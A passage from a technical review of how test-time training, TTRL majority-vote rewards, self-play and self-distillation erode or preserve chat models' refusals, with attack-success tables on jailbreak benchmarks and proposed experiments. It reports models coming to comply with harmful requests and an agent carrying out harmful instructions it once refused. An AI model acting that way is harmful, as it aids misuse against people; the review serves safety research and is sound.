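### The missing test on practice puzzles

Practice puzzles are a different case, because the loss covers answers and the training can run to hundreds of steps. No one appears to have published measurements of a chat model's refusals after this kind of training. Researchers rarely have a reason to check. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Perplexity* that studies of test-time training usually judge it by perplexity, reward, the loss on later tokens or performance on long texts.

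The specialised systems that compete on ARC would also be poor subjects for such a test. The system in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) makes 64 passes over each puzzle's examples. Its developers had cut the model's vocabulary to single letters, digits and a few special tokens, so it could not write an ordinary refusal, whatever its weights. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) deals with ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of the puzzles. Its 4-billion-weight model was trained for 34,000 steps on solved puzzles before any training on individual tasks. If that model complied with harmful requests, nobody could tell which stage of training was responsible.

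A useful test would start from ordinary chat models that refuse reliably, and could run as follows:

1. Train a fresh adapter on the practice puzzles made from each of about 30 ARC tasks, using settings fixed in advance that measurably improve accuracy on the puzzles.
2. Ask each adapted model a set of plain harmful requests, once with the worked examples in the prompt and once without them. Give the original model exactly the same prompts.
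3. Repeat the requests after random weight changes of the same size, and after the same number of steps on general instructions.
4. Label every answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or broken output, and test harmless requests in the same way.

The version with worked examples in the prompt matters most for systems that reset after every query, while the version without them applies to systems that keep the adapter.

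The same design would answer the question about prompts if harmless prompts replaced the puzzles and the harmful request itself served as one more training text for comparison. It would need many more than 50 requests. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR@10 from 4% to 8% at the 5% significance level requires about 550 requests per condition, or fewer if the analysis pairs each request's results before and after the update.

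Adapters trained on a single puzzle seem likely to cause little or no erosion, since most models kept their refusals after 200 steps on school mathematics. Adapters shared between tasks deserve a separate test. Akyürek and colleagues found that one adapter trained on examples from many tasks did worse than separate adapters on ARC but better on BIG-Bench Hard, which gives developers a reason to use a shared adapter for varied reasoning questions. The shared adapter's training data would be closer than a single puzzle's to the general instruction sets that weakened refusals in every model Cao and colleagues tested.

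## Updates on the model's own answers

When a problem has no known answer, unlike a practice puzzle, a system can train the model on answers the model itself has produced. The loss then covers the opening words of the reply, where a refusal would appear. Nobody checks these answers, so the effect on safety depends on which answers the model produces and which ones the system rewards.

### How TTRL turns agreement into a reward

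Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning for questions that have a short final answer. At each training step, the system does the following for every question in the batch:

1. It samples 64 answers from the current model.
2. It extracts the final answer from each one and takes the most common as the label.
3. It keeps 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
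4. It changes the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

The next step samples from the changed model, so the labels can improve as the model does. For the weight change, the system uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage raises an answer's probability, and a negative one lowers it. If all 32 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

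The method can work even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight samples give 9, 9, 12, 7, 15, 20, 31 and 40. The label is 9, so the two 9s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly gets nothing. The other five answers are wrong and get nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the majority label was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

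TTRL also changes behaviour that it does not reward. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, training cut the average answer length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2,339 tokens to 624, although the reward did not depend on length. Refusals could also change as a side effect. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most later versions still rely on how often an answer occurs, so safety results for the original version remain relevant.

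### Refusals in a majority vote

A harmful request has no correct final answer to extract. In the main experiments of Khattar and colleagues, the system used the last token of each reply as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few phrases, while the endings of harmful answers vary widely. The table shows how this could affect eight sampled replies.

| Prompt | Last words of the eight replies | Label | Replies that earn the reward |
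|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 12 five times, then 9, 10 and 15 | 12 | The five that agree |
| Harmful request, usually refused | "that" in six refusals, two different words in two harmful answers | "that" | The six refusals |
| Harmful request, usually answered | "that" in three refusals, five different words in five harmful answers | "that" | The three refusals |

In the last row, the model complies more often than it refuses, but the refusals win the vote because they match each other. The harmful answers are scattered and lose, as scattered wrong answers do in mathematics. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful answer has an advantage of −0.77. If each update adds a tenth of the advantage to the log-probability of each kind of reply, the chance of refusal rises from 37.5% to 42% after one update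 and to about 84% after ten.

The vote can also favor harmful answers. If they all ended with the same offer of further help and the refusals varied, training would reinforce compliance.

### Results for five chat models

Khattar and colleagues applied TTRL to five chat models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters for 250 steps on about 83 AMC mathematics problems, with eight problems per step, so each problem came up about 24 times per model. They then measured ASR on three collections of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusals. In a separate experiment, they supplemented the mathematics problems with 50 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions.

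The table gives ASR before and after training, in percent.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k, mathematics only | WildJailbreak, mathematics only | Llama Artifacts, mathematics only | JailbreakV-28k, with harmless instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 24 | 40 → 34 | 70 → 67 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 21 | 36 → 38 | 76 → 77 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 7 | 20 → 19 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
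| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 4 | 35 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 90 → 92 | 1 → 3 |

Training on mathematics alone changed the attack success rate by 3 points or less in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the rate fell in the other two. One of those falls, 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B, remains unexplained. It probably does not reflect a general gain in safety, because the same model's rate barely changed on the other two collections. The same kind of run raised Llama-3.2-3B's AMC score from 22.0% to 31.5%, so the stable results do not simply mean that the training had no effect.

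With the harmless instructions added, ASR rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 points and by 9 on average. This is the most direct evidence that a model can become less safe by training on its own answers to harmless prompts. But these runs lasted 350 steps, to keep the amount of mathematics roughly the same, so the longer training may account for part of the rise. The effect was small in the largest model. Starting ASRs for the same model and collection sometimes differ by 14 to 18 points between experiments, probably because the test prompts differed. A result on one set of prompts may therefore not carry over to another.

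All these updates are much larger than an update for a single query. A 350-step run with the added instructions processed about 1,050 instruction prompts, so each of the 50 instructions appeared about 21 times. The results are therefore most relevant to systems that keep their updated weights from one query to the next.

In the runs that mixed jailbreak prompts into the mathematics, ASR on held-out prompts from the same collection fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant. That fits most of the results, because refusal was usually dominant at the start. Three cases started with an ASR above 50%, however, and only one of those clearly got worse:

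| Model, trained with Llama Artifacts prompts | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 88 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B initially complied with about three-quarters of the prompts and ended up complying with none. The last row of the worked example shows the same pattern, where refusals win the vote even though they are not the most common behaviour.

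### What the labels reward

Khattar and colleagues suggest that last-token labels explain why refusals grew more strongly than compliance. In a preliminary experiment, they changed the rule so that any reply without a number received an empty label. Refusals became even stronger for some combinations of model and collection, but not all. A likely reason is that harmful instructions often contain numbers, such as quantities or numbered steps, while refusals rarely do. Refusals would then share the empty label, while many of the harmful answers would each have their own label.

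So some of the apparent safety gain depends on how a program reads the end of a reply, and a different program could show a loss instead. Some of the gain may also come from damaged output. After training with the Llama Artifacts prompts, Llama-3-8B solved none of the AMC problems, compared with 14.0% after training on mathematics alone. Llama-3.2-1B, trained with WildJailbreak prompts, often replied to mathematics problems with a stock sentence giving the answer as 0. Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier used as the judge, would probably count such replies as safe.

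The same labels give reason to doubt that rewards for following the harmless instructions made the models more compliant in general. Two good answers to "Write a short story about a lighthouse" need not end with the same word, and agreement on the last word is weak evidence that either answer follows the instruction. The rewarded replies may have been the ones with a common ending, such as a cheerful offer of more help. A run with the same prompts and random rewards would show whether the content of the vote matters.

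### The missing penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, and q(y) is the new one. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* uses a known result about the best achievable model under this objective. For a simple reward of 0 or 1, it is

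q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(reward/β)

The penalty therefore limits how far training can multiply the odds of a rewarded answer. Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time and a faulty label rewards compliance. With β = 1, training can multiply the odds of compliance by up to 2.7, raising its probability from 2% to about 5%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability can reach 99.8%.

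Khattar and colleagues set β to 0, so their objective did not penalise the models for moving away from their starting behaviour. The stable ASR after mathematics training is more impressive without such a penalty, but a penalty might have prevented the rise in ASR after training on the harmless instructions.

It also bears on the disagreement, described earlier, over whether reinforcement learning on correct answers preserves refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after such training but rose by 25 after supervised training on written reasoning. Its reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty, but β was only 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At the theoretical optimum, penalties that weak impose practically no limit on how far the model moves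 from its starting point, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main reason harmful answers fell.

The average also hides a difference between chat models and base models. On the largest test set, 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection, the rate of harmful answers changed as follows:

| Starting model | Training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
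| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model | Mathematics, one of two algorithms | 62.6 | 38.0 |

The large fall in the base model pulls the average down, and it cannot be evidence that safety training survives. The 32-billion-weight chat model's rise of almost six points is unlikely to be due to chance, although there was no comparable rise on the four smaller test sets. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised training. Two supervised versions of the same 32-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3% of the BeaverTails requests. However, the supervised models learned from solutions written by other systems, so they differed in their data as well as their training method.

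### Self-play on coding tasks

A model can also write its own questions, as in the self-play runs of Shao and colleagues described earlier. In their method, Absolute Zero, one model both proposes small coding tasks and tries to solve them. It earns rewards for proposing tasks that are useful to learn from and for solving tasks correctly. Absolute Zero checks the answers by running the code in a Python interpreter, not by majority vote.

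Shao and colleagues ran 200 steps of self-play themselves and also tested four models that the method's developers had trained and released. The table covers these released models. The first two result columns show the share of safe answers on two collections of harmful requests, and the last shows the refusal rate on requests for malicious code.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) |
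|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety fell in every comparison, and refusals of malicious coding requests almost vanished. The training consisted entirely of writing and solving code, so the damage may have been greatest on the subject closest to the training data. But none of these models refused reliably even before self-play, when they gave unsafe answers to between 29.5% and 36% of the HarmBench requests. The experiment shows that long self-training can reduce a model's already limited safety behavior, but it is weak evidence about chat models with thorough safety training.

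Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the 7-billion-weight Coder model. They examined the tasks and solutions that it had generated and found no harmful content. They then collected every correctly solved task from the self-play run and used the collection for ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the starting model:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B Coder | Safe answers to 400 HarmBench requests | Safe rate |
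|---|---|---|
| None | 282 | 70.5% |
| Reinforcement learning through self-play | 254 | 63.5% |
| Supervised training on the same correct solutions | 209 | 52.25% |

Supervised training lowered the score by 18.25 points, more than two and a half times as much as reinforcement learning did. Both methods used solutions from the self-play run, so the difference must come from how each method used them. Shao and colleagues suggest that pressure from the training objective is a main cause. However, they do not report matching the two runs for the size of the weight change or the improvement in coding, so the supervised run may simply have changed the model more.

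SEAgent, a computer-using agent, trains itself on tasks that grow harder as its skills improve. After this training, it completed 55.3% of the unsafe tasks in a safety test, up from 39.5%. Some of this increase could come from greater skill, because the agent had also become much better at using a computer. For example, its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But Shao and colleagues also show cases in which the agent carried out harmful instructions that it had refused before training, which greater skill cannot explain.

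### Do a model's own answers protect it?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect less forgetting when a model trains on its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Training only on its own correct answers changes the mix to 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original. If the model instead learns to match a teacher whose correct answers are all in style B, the divergence is 2.30. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original.

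Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that earn full reward. This holds even without a KL penalty. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

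They also separated the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of penalizing wrong ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as the model changed, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training that penalized wrong answers but used a fixed dataset caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. So the protection came from training on fresh samples, which researchers call on-policy training.

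This offers one explanation for the self-play comparison. The supervised run used a fixed collection of the model's own solutions from many stages of training, some of which the starting model might never have written. However, *RL's Razor* also reports that supervised training on answers from a model that had finished reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. A fixed collection is therefore not always harmful, and the mismatch in training strength remains a plausible cause of the extra damage in self-play.

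Neither the theorem nor the experiments deal with refusals. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training preserves behavior that conflicts with the reward. If the label for a harmful request rewards compliance, the model closest to the original that earns full reward always complies with that request.

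Work on self-distillation shows that the protection depends on the method. In self-distillation, one copy of the model acts as a teacher and sees extra text, such as a demonstration or feedback. A second copy learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy self-distillation causes substantially less forgetting than supervised training, and that one model could learn several skills in turn without losing earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that on-policy self-distillation gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO, while models given supervised training on the teacher's saved answers learned less and forgot more.

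By July 2026, the evidence was less favourable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that the same self-distillation method forgot more than GRPO when a model learned a series of tasks, and that it could collapse. They attribute this partly to a loop in which teacher and student reinforce each other's errors. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that this literature can be confusing because two different methods share the name "self-distillation fine-tuning". The 2024 method trains on a fixed set of the model's rewritten answers, while the 2026 method samples new ones throughout, so findings about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

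While these studies measured abilities, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) measured safety. Its results are the strongest evidence against relying on a model's own answers to protect its safety training. The researchers repeatedly distilled two 14-billion-weight chat models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, using the latest student as the next teacher. In one experiment, Qwen3 trained on its own replies to 20 harmful requests, all of which it had initially refused or answered safely. The teacher also received text from a simulated user who accepted refusals and often praised them. Even so, with on-policy training, the model's rate of compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%.

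Harmless prompts had different effects depending on how the researchers chose them. Randomly generated ones did not make the models less safe. Prompts selected for their estimated effect on compliance did:

| Model and training on selected harmless prompts | SORRY-Bench compliance before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, on-policy | 31 | 53 |
| Qwen3 14B, teacher's answers | 31 | 83 |
| Phi-4 14B, on-policy | 26 | 70 |
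| Phi-4 14B, teacher's answers | 26 | 70 |

On-policy training did less damage in Qwen3, as *RL's Razor* would suggest, but not in Phi-4. SORRY-Bench measures compliance without grading how harmful the answer is. On StrongREJECT, which does grade harmfulness, on-policy training didn't significantly raise Qwen3's score but raised Phi-4's from 4% to 18%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from the stage of training at which the models scored worst on the two tests combined, so a run stopped at an arbitrary point would usually score better.

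As with selected fine-tuning data, the result for random prompts is the better guide to normal use. Still, the experiment shows that training a model on its own answers to harmless prompts is not guaranteed to preserve its safety training. Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, the damage was greater in the larger ones. Mathematics and instruction-following scores held up in the runs on harmful requests, so a developer who monitored only usefulness could have missed the change.

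### Why mathematics and open-ended instructions differ

Training on mathematics does not protect refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after supervised training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Training on the model's own answers cannot be the whole explanation either, because Khattar and colleagues also used the model's own answers for the harmless instructions.

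A more promising explanation is that the reward in mathematics is unrelated to willingness to help. A chat model attempts almost every mathematics problem, so the vote only distinguishes between attempts. GRPO's advantages average zero across the answers to a question, so when every answer is an attempt, attempting is neither reinforced nor discouraged overall. Replies to an open-ended request may also decline, hedge or ask for more information. Suppose eight of ten replies carry out a request and two decline, and four of the eight share the winning label. The average advantage is +0.20 for the replies that help and −0.82 for those that decline. Repeated over many prompts, such updates could teach the model to decline less often.

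*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* formalizes part of this argument by proving that reinforcement learning leaves the safety of the answers to a prompt unchanged if reward and safety are statistically independent for that prompt. Because the theorem treats each prompt separately, it predicts no damage from harmless instructions either, since every answer to them is safe. But a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit learned on harmless prompts can carry over to harmful ones. In practice, the condition that matters is therefore probably that reward is independent of the model's willingness to comply.

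This explanation would also fit the result for random harmless prompts in self-distillation, where no vote rewards helpful replies over cautious ones. But Khattar and colleagues did not measure how often their models declined the UltraFeedback prompts, or whether refusals of harmless requests fell after training. If the explanation is right, the rise in ASR should shrink when the training set excludes every prompt the model sometimes declines.

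Longer training on self-generated labels may bring too little benefit to justify the risks to safety training. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model for 15 rounds on labels chosen by majority vote among its own answers. The model's accuracy on mathematics peaked at round 4 and had declined by the end. They did not test safety, but a service that kept updating past the peak would be changing the model's weights without making it more accurate.

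## Step count, learning rate and the size of the damage

Comparing updates by step count is fair only if the steps are the same size. How far an update moves the weights also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and, with LoRA, the scaling factor. A single test-time step can therefore move the weights further than several smaller steps.

### How far one step moves the weights

In the plain gradient steps described so far, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Antonelli and colleagues, Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues all used AdamW instead, a variant of the popular optimizer Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, each step does the following:

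m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

weight ← weight − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, the correction turns m into g and v into g², so the weight moves by η × g/(|g| + ε). Unless the gradient is as tiny as ε, its size cancels out and the weight moves by almost exactly η, with the gradient's sign setting the direction. With a learning rate of 0.00002, weights with gradients of 10, 0.01 and −0.00001 all move by 0.00002. In a plain gradient step, the first would move a million times as far as the third.

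On Adam's first step, a prompt that the model already predicts almost perfectly moves the weights about as far as a surprising one. Gradient clipping, which scales down large gradients, makes no difference to this step. In ordinary fine-tuning this hardly matters, because the first step is one of hundreds and developers often raise the learning rate gradually from near zero. But a system that restarts Adam for each query and takes one step moves the weights the full distance every time.

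With LoRA, the size of an update also depends on a scaling factor, s, so the learning rate alone is an incomplete measure of it. The adapted model computes with W + sBA, where B normally starts at zero and A starts with small random numbers. On the first step, A has no gradient because B is zero, so only B moves, by about η in every entry. The weight matrix then changes by s times the new B times A, so doubling s doubles the change. LoRA software usually sets s to α/r, where r is the rank and the developer chooses α. Antonelli and colleagues used a variant that divides α by √r instead, which at rank 16 makes s four times as large for the same α.

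### One test-time step and one pass over Alpaca

For full fine-tuning, multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a nominal dose, which is roughly how far a weight would move if every step pushed it in the same direction. The Alpaca run of Qi and colleagues took about 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, for a nominal dose of about 0.008. The clean-prompt update of Qwen3 8B took one step at 0.00005, so the Alpaca run's nominal dose was about 160 times as large.

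However, different batches push a weight in different directions, so many of the 400 steps cancel. If the directions were completely random, the typical net movement would grow with the square root of the number of steps, to 20 × 0.00002, or 0.0004. The pass over Alpaca would then move the weight only eight times as far as the test-time step.

The single step was larger with LoRA. The LoRA figure below assumes a matrix with 4,096 columns and the default starting values in PEFT, the software library that Antonelli and colleagues used.

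| Update | Typical movement of a weight |
|---|---|
| One full fine-tuning step, Qwen3 8B | 0.00005 |
| One LoRA step, Qwen3 8B | About 0.0005 |
| One pass over Alpaca, Llama-2, if step directions are random | About 0.0004 |
| One pass over Alpaca, Llama-2, if all steps agree | About 0.008 |

The true figure for Alpaca lies between the last two rows, so one LoRA step on one prompt may have moved the weights anywhere from a seventeenth as far as a pass over Alpaca to slightly further than that pass. The earlier comparison by step count relied on learning rates being similar, so it underestimates how far updates like this one move the weights. A developer might well choose a lower learning rate, though. The rerun of an early test-time method, mentioned in the first section, used 0.000005 for its larger models, a tenth of the full fine-tuning rate here.

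### Changing the settings in ordinary fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues repeated their Alpaca training with a higher learning rate, 0.00005, and with batches of 64, 32 and 16 examples instead of 128. Higher rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. But smaller batches also mean more steps per pass, about 3,250 with batches of 16. At that batch size and the higher rate, the nominal dose is 20 times that of the original run, so part of the apparent effect of batch size may be due to dose.

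More passes over the data did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting also makes a model worse at writing harmful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that another team had found that harm generally increased with more passes, and that researchers had rarely explored the learning rate or the optimizer.

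The learning rate may explain the disagreement. When Kim and colleagues trained at 0.00005, refusals failed early and the attack success rate stayed high however long training continued. At a lower rate, longer training reduced the damage, with the attack success rate falling from 15.56% to 8.56% while the model's usefulness stayed the same or improved.

Guan and colleagues varied the settings for training on the outlier examples they had selected from Dolly. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. It peaked with batches of 10 to 20 examples, and with training sets of 50 to 100. They suggest a cautious learning rate as a simple defence. Random examples may need a higher rate to cause the same harmfulness, because Guan and colleagues chose theirs for the damage those examples do.

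Kim and colleagues make the strongest claim for better settings. They tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of steps for three chat models trained on Dolly. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best settings they found. The last column gives the models' score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | AdvBench ASR (%) | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | Harmless prompts (%) |
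|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.96 → 4.62 | 57.50 → 48.85 | 80.48 → 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46 → 13.27 | 83.10 → 66.70 | 88.57 → 80.00 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.04 → 18.27 | 79.95 → 65.65 | 82.86 → 77.62 |

Better settings removed between three-fifths and four-fifths of the harmful answers to the plain requests in AdvBench, but the improvement on WildJailbreak was much smaller. The comparison has no scores from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining attack success rate came from the training. All three models also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the gain may come from the models being more reluctant to answer anything.

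The effect on usefulness depended on the dataset. The better settings for Dolly raised Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89. The better settings for Alpaca cut the model's attack success rate from 18.46% to 8.08%, but also lowered its MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.67.

Other ways of limiting how far the weights moved also helped. Llama-2 trained on Dolly had an AdvBench ASR of 3.72% with LoRA and 9.62% with full fine-tuning and gradient clipping. Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher ASRs.

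But distance is not the only thing that matters. Llama-2 had ASRs of 0.0% and 0.19% after training on samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, compared with 15.96% and 18.46% after training on Dolly and Alpaca, although the samples were about the same size as those datasets and the amounts of training were similar. In a related finding, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that as harmless fine-tuning made models less safe, their weights drifted further along directions associated with danger, while movement along directions associated with safety did not change.

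These experiments support the view that poor settings cause much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, at least for plain requests to small models. They are less reassuring about test-time training because finding good settings takes many trial runs, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a test-time system has to choose its settings before it sees the prompt.

### Why more steps went with less damage

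In the clean-prompt experiment, longer test-time training seems safer. The table gives average ASR@10 in percent, calculated from the full results of Antonelli and colleagues.

| Gradient steps | AdvBench, LoRA (7 models) | AdvBench, full fine-tuning (5 models) | JailbreakBench, LoRA (7 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
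| 10 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

One step did the most damage in every column, and ten steps did the least. However, Antonelli and colleagues chose settings separately for each step count, and the longer runs mostly used gentler ones. With LoRA, the nominal dose is the number of steps times the learning rate times s. For Qwen3 8B, the ten-step run's nominal dose was about a third of the one-step run's, so its lower ASR@10 (2%, compared with 16%) is unsurprising.

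The Llama3 8B results also fit an explanation based on dose. The two- and five-step LoRA runs had the largest nominal doses, and both ended with an ASR@10 of 22%. The one- and ten-step runs had the smallest and ended at 0% and 2%. A single step therefore did no damage to this model, which the falling average obscures.

The relationship between dose and damage is less consistent under full fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B's nominal dose rose fourfold between the one-step and ten-step runs, but ASR@10 fell from 6% to 2%, a difference of only two requests out of 50. Qwen2.5 7B gives stronger evidence that total dose alone doesn't explain the damage. Its one-step and five-step runs had the same nominal dose, but ASR@10 was 36% after the single large step and 6% after the five small ones. In Gemma 7B, ASR@10 was 18% after one step and 6% after two steps of half the size.

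One large step may do more damage than several small ones. Alternatively, the small steps may have partly cancelled each other out, leaving the weights closer to where they started, or the longer runs may have produced more broken answers, which count as safe.

In each of seven pairs of runs, the model and settings were the same, but one run had two to two and a half times as many steps. The longer run's ASR@10 was on average 2 points higher on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench. On AdvBench, six of the seven pairs differed by at most one request, and in the other pair ASR@10 rose from 4% to 14%. These comparisons give no sign that extra steps protect refusals, but they are too few and too noisy to measure how much harm extra steps do.

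The data therefore cannot separate the effect of step count from that of the learning rate. An experiment could do so by testing every combination of the two while keeping the LoRA rank, scaling factor and prompts fixed. The numbers in this grid are nominal doses, as multiples of the smallest:

| | Rate η | Rate 2η | Rate 4η | Rate 8η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
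| 4 steps | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 steps | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Four combinations have a dose of 8. If only the total dose matters, all four should give about the same ASR@10. If large steps are especially dangerous, one step at 8η should do the most damage. If the path gradually bends towards sensitive directions, as in the second-order account of erosion, eight steps at η should do the most damage.

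As in the tests proposed earlier, the experimenter should check for broken answers and for gains on ordinary questions, and also record how far the weights moved. A combination that ruins refusals but also makes the model useless matters little in practice, because no developer would choose it. With the 550 requests suggested earlier and ten answers to each, the grid needs 88,000 answers per model.

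### The safety basin

The idea that large steps are especially dangerous fits a common account of how refusals depend on the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open-weight chat models in random directions and tested the altered models on 80 AdvBench requests. The models kept refusing after small movements, but beyond a certain distance refusals collapsed almost at once. General abilities declined more gradually, and the models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models keep refusing the "safety basin".

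*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that one large step can carry a model out of the safe region, while many small steps might keep it inside. But small steps help only if the path turns or stops before the region's edge, because ten small steps in a straight line end in the same place as one step ten times as long.

The edge looks sharp partly because of how researchers measure it. Peng and colleagues scored only the model's most likely answer to each request. Suppose the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 90%, and every other answer is harmful. The most likely answer is still a refusal, so the model seems to be inside the basin. But the chance of at least one harmful answer among ten sampled answers rises from about 10% to 65%. Scoring one answer per request can therefore miss erosion that ASR@10 would detect. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025),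 in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found the same flat-bottomed shape when they scored complete answers as right or wrong, but a smooth slope when they measured probabilities. They argue that thresholds do not fully explain the basin, because generated sentences often changed inside it while the final answers stayed correct.

The basin's width also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin, 100 minus the attack success rate, over random changes to the weights. For one version of Mistral-7B, the average was 74 with the default system prompt and 21 with none. A provider that tests updates under one system prompt therefore can't assume another will give the same protection.

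Random changes to the weights are a poor guide to the effects of training. Chen and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B loses no safety on AdvBench in more than 90% of random directions when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. The one-step full fine-tuning update that raised Qwen2.5 7B's ASR@10 from 2% to 36% moved each weight by only about 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller. Ten sampled answers are a more sensitive test than one, but a gap this large suggests that the direction of the update matters far more than its size. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2 tolerated less noise and stopped refusing at a standard deviation of about 0.004, but that is still 80 times the size of the one-step update.

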